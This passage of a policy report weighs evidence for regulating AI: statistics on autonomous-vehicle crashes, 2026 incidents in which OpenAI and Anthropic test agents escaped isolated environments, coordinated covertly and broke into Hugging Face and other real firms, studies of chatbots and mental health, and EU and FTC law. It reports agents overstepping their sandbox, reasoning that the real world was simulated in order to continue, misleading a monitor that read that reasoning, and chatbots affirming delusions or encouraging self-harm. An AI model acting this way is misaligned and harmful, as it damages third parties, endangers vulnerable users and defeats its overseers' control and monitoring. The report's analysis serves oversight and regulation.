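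The same data show how badly shares can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates, which lets it include companies that don't publish mileage. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 percent of injury crashes, compared with 17 percent for human drivers. The ratio is 2.9, high enough to pass the first test in the drug screen. But Waymo has 48 percent *fewer* of these collisions per mile than human drivers do. They make up a larger share only because Waymo's rate for other injury crashes is even further below the human rate.

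However, a low crash rate does not rule out a serious defect. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 driverless cars because of one crash. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Several more people would have been dragged before a statistical pattern emerged. Cruise could find the fault from one case because the car had recorded what its software did.

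### Agents that broke out of their tests

AI agents leave similar records, and in 2026 developers used them to reconstruct several break-ins. In one case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents on isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

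Agents stuck on those tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, although they were supposed to work alone. They exploited flaws in the same store to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of the company's production systems using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and security flaws the agents discovered themselves. They ran code on dozens of servers and copied private data. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test, so the attack did not improve their scores.

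Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. OpenAI linked the alarm to the attack the next day and told the public on July 21.

OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) left out most of the warnings. In August the company added that an internal team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May. OpenAI's technical report describes two further alerts. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the test and decided that they did not need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package store. Staff took the store offline, made repairs and restarted the tests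 on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, the week of the attack. Outsiders have therefore checked that week much more closely than the two months of warnings before it. The warnings may matter more to a regulator because they show what the company could have known in time.

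Anthropic began its review on July 23. It searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. In every case, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. In the most damaging incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

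Anthropic at first described all this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct matches what their developers intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they repeatedly wrote that they believed it. Anthropic later changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 percent of its steps. Adding stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit this, but no less likely to go ahead. The model abandoned its original plan only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also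 regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, found that the command to do so didn't work, and eventually broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic's first search had missed the whole set of runs that included this one. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

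### Three in 141,006

Anthropic's first review seems to provide a denominator, which most incident reports lack. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, or one in 47,000. Because there were so few incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, or about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

But other choices look just as natural and give completely different answers:

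| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in the first review | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs with a break-in | 141,006 runs in the first review | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |
| Runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful | 150 simulated runs modeled on the incidents | 82% |

Simply changing the first calculation to four in 141,006 would be wrong, because the fourth incident was not among those runs.

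The total of 141,006 runs is a poor denominator, mainly because most of those runs probably never gave the model an opportunity to break in. To do so, the model had to find an open connection, and usually it also had a task it could not finish by legitimate means. If only 20 runs met those conditions, the rate among them would be 6 in 20, or 30 percent. Anthropic hasn't published the actual number of such runs, which matters far more than the confidence interval. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the incidents as independent. All of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and four of the six runs attacked the same company.

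The simulated runs come closer to measuring the right thing, which is how often a model misbehaves once it has the opportunity. Newer models misbehaved less often, at 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. But the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behavior, and the models did severe harm only after correctly concluding that at least part of the situation was fake. As with the blackmail tests, a regulator who wanted to estimate how often the behavior would occur in real use would have to multiply such a rate by how often the conditions arise there. Anthropic thinks those conditions are unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released products have safeguards that these tests lacked.

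### When one event is enough

A regulator can know very little about how often a behavior occurs and still have an excellent account of one incident. One incident should be enough to act on if logs show what caused the harm, no other explanation fits, and a repeat could be severe.

We don't need a control group to know that Hugging Face's private data would not have been copied in July without the AI behavior. A single documented case also proves that the behavior can cause this kind of harm, which is all that general causation requires.

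The severity of a repeat matters because a single event is weak evidence of frequency. Suppose an agent has broken into an outside company once in a million runs. The plausible range for the true rate is about 0.025 to 5.6 per million. Over ten million similar runs a year, that would be between one break-in every four years and 56 a year. If each break-in did $20 million of damage, the expected harm would be at least $5 million a year. Better isolation that cost $1 million a year and prevented most break-ins would therefore be worth requiring even at the low end of the range. Closing down a service worth $100 million a year would make sense only if there were more than five break-ins a year. Because the range extends well below and well above five, the regulator would need to learn more about the rate before closing the service.

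It can be difficult to tell whether any other explanation fits, because logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why. Anthropic had the full transcripts when it called its incidents mainly operational, but it later reached a different view from the same transcripts and new experiments. Sealing the test environment was justified whether the setup or the model was at fault, so a regulator could have required it in July without waiting to find out which. If the model was at fault, it also needs retraining, and the concern extends to wherever else people use it.

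Investigators should also be careful with a model's own account of its reasons. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that everything was simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

A skeptic could object that with so many people using AI, something bizarre is bound to happen to somebody, and that rules made in response to bizarre events tend to be bad. This objection is strong when the only link is timing, as when a patient uses a chatbot and is later hospitalized. It is much weaker when the logs show each step that led to the harm. Even then, it applies to severity, because the case that reaches the news is probably worse than the typical one. The regulator should therefore estimate the harm a repeat would probably cause, and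 not assume that every repeat would be as bad as the first.

Waiting for a second event also carries risk. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. When the alert came on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, no outside company was known to have suffered serious damage. If near misses had counted as incidents, a regulator that knew about the alert would have had something to act on then. Existing legal tests may not fit such cases. In the General Motors wheel case, the government had to show a "significant number of failures", which would be hard to find in one break-in, however well documented.

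The most serious objection is that if one disclosed event could take a product off the market, developers would have good reason not to search for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. A regulator can make developers less reluctant to search by using single events mainly to trigger inquiries, outside reviews and narrow fixes, and by treating a company that hid an incident more severely than one that reported it. The regulator would still have to order a halt if the next event could be catastrophic and no narrower measure would prevent it.

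## Evidence from people who use chatbots

Logs mostly show the cause when an AI agent copies a company's data, but they show much less about why someone who has talked to a chatbot for months dies by suicide or becomes delusional. People did both long before chatbots existed, for many reasons. Of the claims about AI harm, the claim that chatbots contribute to self-harm or delusions is therefore the most similar to a claim that exposure to a toxic substance contributed to a disease.

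### What coincidence would produce

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Suppose a billion people use chatbots every week, and they are otherwise like everyone else. If chatbots had no effect at all, the expected number of suicides among them would be

1,000,000,000 × 9/100,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,700 a week

That is nearly 250 deaths a day. If these people use a chatbot three days a week on average, more than 100 of them would die each day having used one that day.

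Some would also leave disturbing transcripts. Suppose that one in ten of the 90,000 who die each year had discussed suicide with a chatbot, and that the chatbot had answered 5 percent of them badly. Families would then find about 450 damning transcripts a year, even if none of the answers had changed what anybody did. A few dozen lawsuits and news stories are therefore weak evidence that chatbots cause suicides. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of such stories, found at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had played a part. It urges caution because the details come from the media.

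The same arithmetic doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the risk by 1 percent, they would cause 900 extra deaths a year, which would be easy to miss because suicide rates also change for other reasons. Even a much larger harm could leave the total unchanged. If chatbots talked 2,000 people a year out of suicide and pushed 2,000 others into it, the total would still be 90,000 and the relative risk would be 1. A regulator would still want to know what went wrong in those 2,000 deaths.

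### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at the time above 800 million, which gives these totals:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
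|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the figures are uncertain. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary users, those errors would amount to about 0.05 percent of users, which is most of the estimate for psychosis and mania.

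Even perfect figures would show only how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, not how many are in crisis because of it. But with this many people, small effects matter. If ChatGPT's answers led one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people in the first row to die by suicide, 120 more people would die each week. Preventing suicides at the same rate would save 120 people a week.

OpenAI also reported that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by an estimated 65 percent. This is evidence about how the model tends to respond, not about whether fewer users hurt themselves. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

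### What the experiments found

Experiment, one of Hill's viewpoints, is especially useful here because people who seek out chatbots may differ from people who don't. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the trials described here, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions act warm and eager for a relationship with the user, and others cold and formal. They randomly assigned each person to a version and to conversations about either emotional topics or politics.

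After four weeks, people who used the warm and cold versions had the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional topics did slightly worse than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11), enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. But they did no worse than a separate group of people who had used the model only once. Those who discussed emotional topics may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, although the people in the separate group were not randomly assigned to it.

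Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependence. About 23 percent of participants became sadder about ending their conversations while enjoying the model less. The table gives the odds ratios for this pattern. The intervals and relative risks are rough conversions from the published p-values and rates of harm.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm model or cold model | 1.28 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 |
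| Warm model and emotional topics, or neither | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.5 |

These relative risks compare one way of using a chatbot with another, and the outcome is a pattern of feelings, not self-harm or delusions.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller trial with a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

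None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. Among 2,028 people over four weeks, the expected number of suicides is about 0.01. Researchers would need to follow about 260,000 users and 260,000 non-users for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubled risk. The trials are fairly reassuring about the average person's mood over a month, but they provide almost no evidence about rare, severe harms among people who are already unwell.

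### Is more use worse?

The risk from a chemical usually rises with the dose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that looked for a similar pattern in chatbot use. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time using it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting levels on these measures.

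The trial randomly assigned participants to type or speak and to discuss a particular kind of topic, but they chose how long to talk, so this apparent dose-response relationship may not be causal. For example, someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and also used ChatGPT more. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

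The dose could also be the chatbot's warmth, which Kirk and colleagues did randomize. On their scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), attachment peaked at about 0.5 and then fell, apparently because people found the warmest version off-putting. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. A developer could not fairly cite the fall above 0.5 as proof that warmth has no effect. A regulator that banned only extreme warmth would still allow the versions that create the most attachment.

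The length of a single conversation may matter too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can fail in long conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night could therefore get worse answers as the conversation goes on.

### Which came first?

The most serious problem with the surveys is that distress may lead people to use chatbots, rather than the reverse. Harvard Kennedy School describes a survey of more than 20,000 American adults in which frequent AI users had 30 percent higher odds of moderate depression. Frequent use could make people depressed, but depressed people could also use AI more because they have more time to fill.

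*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The paper also cites a survey of 1,003 young adults, in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively.

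That last figure is an odds ratio, which is the same in both directions, so the odds of being at risk were also more than twice as high among intensive users. The ratio would be the same whether AI use caused the risk, the risk caused the use, or loneliness caused both. A lawyer could easily mistake it for the doubling of risk that many courts look for.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), however, surveyed users of social chatbots twice and found that more intense use was associated with lower well-being at the second survey, after adjusting for well-being at the first (coefficient −0.11, 95 percent interval −0.20 to −0.03). The effect could run in both directions, since a lonely person might turn to a chatbot and then see even less of other people.

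Individual cases show how hard it is to establish the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who started spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed him with psychosis and started treatment. That heavy use can't have caused the onset of his illness, but it may have made him harder to treat.

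*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from the University of California, San Francisco, in which the chatbot is a more plausible cause. The patient, a 26-year-old woman, had never had psychosis before. But she was taking prescription stimulants, had a family history of mental health problems, and had been awake for 36 hours, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. Any of these might have contributed. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors likewise judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

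### What health records show

Two hospital systems have searched large numbers of patient records for such cases. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reviewed the records of 215,712 mental health patients and classified 28, or 0.013 percent, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of these cases, and that it had rarely triggered new ones. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that people have long had delusions about the technology of their day, such as radio and television, so a delusion about ChatGPT is not by itself evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

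Of the 28 chatbot cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The months after the release make up about 57 percent of the study period, so a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases. But people were also using chatbots much more by then. If use averaged three times its earlier level, we would expect about 22 cases after the release even if GPT-4o was no worse than earlier models. Doctors had probably also become more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer.

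Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The researchers found notes compatible with harm from chatbots for 38 patients, most often worsened delusions. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness. The researchers warned that the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without them.

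Despite that warning, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, classed the Danish study as an event in which chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. A regulator that counted this entry as a confirmed harm would be relying on a claim the researchers had declined to make.

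The Danish rate, 0.07 percent, is about five times the rate at Vanderbilt. The Danish team counted more kinds of harm, including eating disorders, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries. Neither figure measures how common the problem is, because doctors did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

### Strong evidence of behavior, weak evidence of harm

None of these studies gives a relative risk of suicide or psychosis for chatbot users compared with similar non-users, so there is no interval to report and the courts' formula for the probability of causation cannot be applied. The 30 percent figure is an odds ratio for depression, and the relative risks of 1.2 and 1.5 are for dependence.

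The evidence is much more consistent about what chatbots do. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users psychotic ideations* reports that researchers sent psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT, and every version sometimes responded inappropriately. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of real conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents that Nagata and colleagues cite, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Some may have misremembered or exaggerated, but even if four in five of these reports were wrong, about 3 percent of those surveyed would still have received such encouragement.

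There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes affirm delusions, and a believable mechanism by which this could make a sick person worse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the reports of psychosis cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. The review is right that this is unproven, but the mechanism, the transcripts and the cases at two hospital systems together make it quite likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions. The evidence that chatbots raise the overall number of suicides is much weaker.

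Chatbots may also help some people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several universities, found that an AI well-being tool reduced students' loneliness and increased their sense of belonging, but the effects were tiny (0.03 to 0.04 on a standardized scale). The tool was designed for well-being, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

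Courts have begun to consider the question in individual cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

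No court is likely to decide that now. In January 2026 the two sides agreed in principle to settle, and in October the company declared bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A group of states then filed a notice in the bankruptcy case raising safety concerns and calling for protections for children (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*). If regulators wait for a court to settle the science, the company may run out of money first.

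The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The case appears not to have reached a verdict yet.

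More families have sued since. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes a case from June. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What a transcript can prove

A chatbot transcript records every message, when it arrived and how long the conversation lasted. It can also show the user's state before the chatbot said anything harmful, and testers can replay the conversation to see whether the bad answer was a fluke. The company's internal flags can show what it knew, which helps determine whether it was careless. People who sue over chemicals rarely have records this good, and the man with mesothelioma described earlier lost because he lacked them.

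In *Raine*, both sides rely on the same conversations. The parents cite answers that they say encouraged their son, and OpenAI cites answers that told him to get help. Neither set shows what he would have done without ChatGPT. A transcript also leaves out most of a person's life, such as events at school or phone calls with friends. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to supply some of this missing information by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

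Some transcripts are much stronger evidence of causation than others. If a boy writes that he is going to tell his mother everything tonight, the chatbot persuades him not to, and he dies the next morning, the chatbot has stopped him from seeking help he was about to seek. That is stronger evidence than even a very long, gloomy conversation, which a despairing person might have had with any listener.

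A court could combine such a transcript with group figures, using the earlier formula. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide by 5 percent, the odds of causation would start at 0.05, and the transcript would have to be more than 20 times as likely if the chatbot was the cause as if it was not. The boy's transcript might meet that test, but the thousand gloomy pages almost certainly would not. But nobody knows the relative risk, so a court has no agreed figure to start from.

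### When the victim's own act comes last

Suicide cases face a legal difficulty that cancer cases do not, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, so anyone who contributed earlier is not liable. The usual exceptions are for defendants who caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, and for those with a special duty to prevent suicide, such as a jail or psychiatric hospital.

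A developer can argue that it is neither. Families can reply that modern courts often ask instead whether the act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a company designs a product to keep lonely teenagers talking and its own systems flag hundreds of messages about self-harm, it can hardly call suicide unforeseeable. This argument seems strong when the company knew about the danger, but it concerns only who should be held responsible for the death. A family still has to prove that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved properly.

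The victim's choice matters much less to a regulator. When cities build barriers on bridges, they need to know only that the barriers are likely to save lives at a reasonable cost, not that the bridges made anyone want to die.

### What a regulator could do with this evidence

The evidence easily justifies demanding information from a chatbot company, including how often its safeguards fail in long conversations and what it does after its systems flag a user. The evidence also supports warning doctors and the public that chatbots may worsen delusions, provided the warning makes clear that causation is unproven.

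This evidence probably also justifies requiring some fixes. Under the illustrative schedule, a regulator can require a fix when there is at least a 20 percent chance that the behavior is harmful, and the chance that affirming delusions harms some users seems well above that. A regulator could therefore require developers to train models not to affirm delusions, to keep safeguards working in long conversations, and to direct people in crisis to human help. It should also check that the fixes don't cause harm themselves. A chatbot that ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide would do well in many tests, but it might leave people alone when they most need help.

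Barring minors from AI companions is harder to judge. The trials found little benefit from companionship on average, so an unnecessary ban would do less harm. But Kirk and colleagues studied adults, and some isolated teenagers may benefit more than the average participant did. A temporary restriction while researchers study adolescents would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

A regulator could also require developers to measure the missing relative risk. Companies often release updates gradually, so the regulator could require OpenAI to give its next safety update to a random half of its users first. With 400 million people in each half, about 3,000 in each would die by suicide in a month at the worldwide rate. Comparing the halves for a month would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percent. The study would require matching users to death records, which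 raises serious privacy problems, and making half of users wait a month would be hard to justify if the update were clearly better. Emergency visits for self-harm are more common than suicides, so a study of those visits could be smaller or shorter.

Withdrawing general-purpose chatbots would go well beyond what the evidence supports. No study shows that they do more harm than good overall, and many users would switch to whichever one was still available.

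## What AI laws and bills require before an authority may act

AI laws differ widely in how they describe the evidence a regulator needs before taking any of these steps. The European Union has the fullest set of triggers, for actions ranging from a request for documents to the withdrawal of a model. The United States has an old consumer protection law, some new state laws that require developers to report incidents, and several proposals in Congress that would let the government or a court block a dangerous model. As of early December 2026, none of those proposals is law.

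### The EU AI Act, step by step

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that provides such a system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident. If someone has died, the deadline is 10 days, and the company must report as soon as it "suspects" that its system was the cause. The law therefore requires less evidence when the harm is worse, which is consistent with the cost-of-error rule.

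The Act sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable likelihood". If the medication chatbot were a high-risk system, learning that five hospital patients had used it would probably not meet the standard, because so many people use chatbots. Logs showing that it told each of them to stop their tablets probably would, even though they might have stopped anyway. The Act also counts incidents that lead to harm "indirectly", so the developer could not refuse to report just because the patients made the final decision.

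Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, though. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay, but it doesn't specify how clear the cause must be. The Commission's guidelines and a Code of Practice fill in the details, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither binds companies or courts. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. It doesn't mention hacking, but the Commission includes cybersecurity breaches. LawAI finds this interpretation compelling because the reports are meant to inform officials about risks that only the developers can see. A developer that disagreed could still take the question to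 court.

The Commission does not have to wait for a report. Articles 90 to 93 give it and its scientific advisers these powers over general-purpose models:

- **Alerts (Article 90).** A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- **Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can demand any information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It needs neither an alert nor evidence of harm.
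- **Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model, or appoint experts to do so, if the information it received is "insufficient" or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require mitigation if an evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The first three steps fit the earlier argument that an authority should need very little evidence to ask for more. Article 93 is stranger, because it requires an evaluation and a serious concern for mitigation but not for withdrawal. Read literally, it lets the Commission take a model off the market whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", on less evidence than it needs to require a mitigation such as a filter. EU judges would probably reject that reading, since they also require restrictions to be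 proportionate, as they did in the case about antibiotics in animal feed. Still, the text leaves the courts to decide how much evidence withdrawal, the most drastic step, requires.

The term "systemic risk" also limits what the Commission can do about the medication chatbot. The Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Even a weak chatbot can tell a patient to stop taking tablets. The developer could therefore argue that the chatbot's bad advice is not a systemic risk, however many patients it puts in hospital and however good the evidence is.

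### The first enforcement case

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in late July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on October 9 that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. They covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

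The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on December 6 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organizations.

The October requests were not premature, because both companies had admitted the break-ins and Article 91 doesn't require any suspicion. The Commission could have sent formal requests in August, though asking the companies to provide documents voluntarily first may have been sensible.

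The Act lets officials ask questions on almost no evidence, but it gives them no equally quick way to order an inexpensive, temporary fix when one well-documented event shows the need for it. By July, logs of the break-ins already justified an order to seal the test environments. The Commission would have to complete its own evaluation before it could require mitigation of a systemic risk under Article 93, unless the developer offered commitments that the Commission could make binding. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation.

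### Harm during testing

The break-ins all happened while the developers were testing their models, and the Act may not cover testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model "prior to" its release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test, and the lawyers Constantin cites think the exemption excludes testing from the Act.

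If they are right, the exemption has a perverse result. Suppose an agent breaks into ten companies during a developer's tests. A regulator would have better evidence of the danger than almost any incident report could provide, but it could not penalize the developer for how it ran the tests and would have to wait until the developer released the model.

The text gives the Commission at least three replies, which are not equally good:

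1. The exemption covers only activity "prior to" release. It would not protect a test on a model that the developer was already selling, although it might protect a test on an unreleased one.
2. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real companies. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. An agent that got out by accident fits it poorly.
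3. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their most powerful models, as well as from their release and use. This is the best reply, because the duty would mean much less if everything that happens during development were exempt.

People familiar with the Commission's plans seem to favor something like the third. Stanciuc reports that they told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is plausible but untested, and further logs and transcripts will do little to settle it because it concerns which activities the law covers. The Commission has a stronger case for its information requests, since both companies have released models that the Act does cover.

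### What the Federal Trade Commission has to show

The FTC needs even less evidence than the European Commission to start asking questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions in writing without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, how they test for and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. The U.S. Supreme Court approved such orders in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), even if they came from "nothing more than official curiosity", as long as the questions were relevant, reasonably definite and within the agency's authority.

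The FTC can issue a complaint only if it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and thinks a case would be in the public interest. A company usually cannot challenge the "reason to believe" finding in court at that stage. In the dispute described earlier, the Supreme Court made the oil companies wait until the agency's case had ended.

To win, the FTC must show much more. It can call a practice unfair only if the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The legal test therefore includes some of the weighing of harms against benefits. The developer of the medication chatbot could argue that patients could have avoided the harm by asking their doctors, and that the chatbot's advice leads more patients to keep taking their tablets than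 to stop.

The FTC's case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, raised the question of how probable an injury must be to count as "likely". A file with data on about 9,300 LabMD patients had become available on a file-sharing network, but nobody had shown that any patient suffered identity theft. The FTC ruled in 2016 that a practice can be "likely" to cause injury if it creates a significant risk, and that a smaller chance is enough when the possible injury is larger. This is close to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about leaded gasoline. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, temporarily blocked the FTC's order and doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. It later threw out the order as too vague, without deciding what "likely" means.

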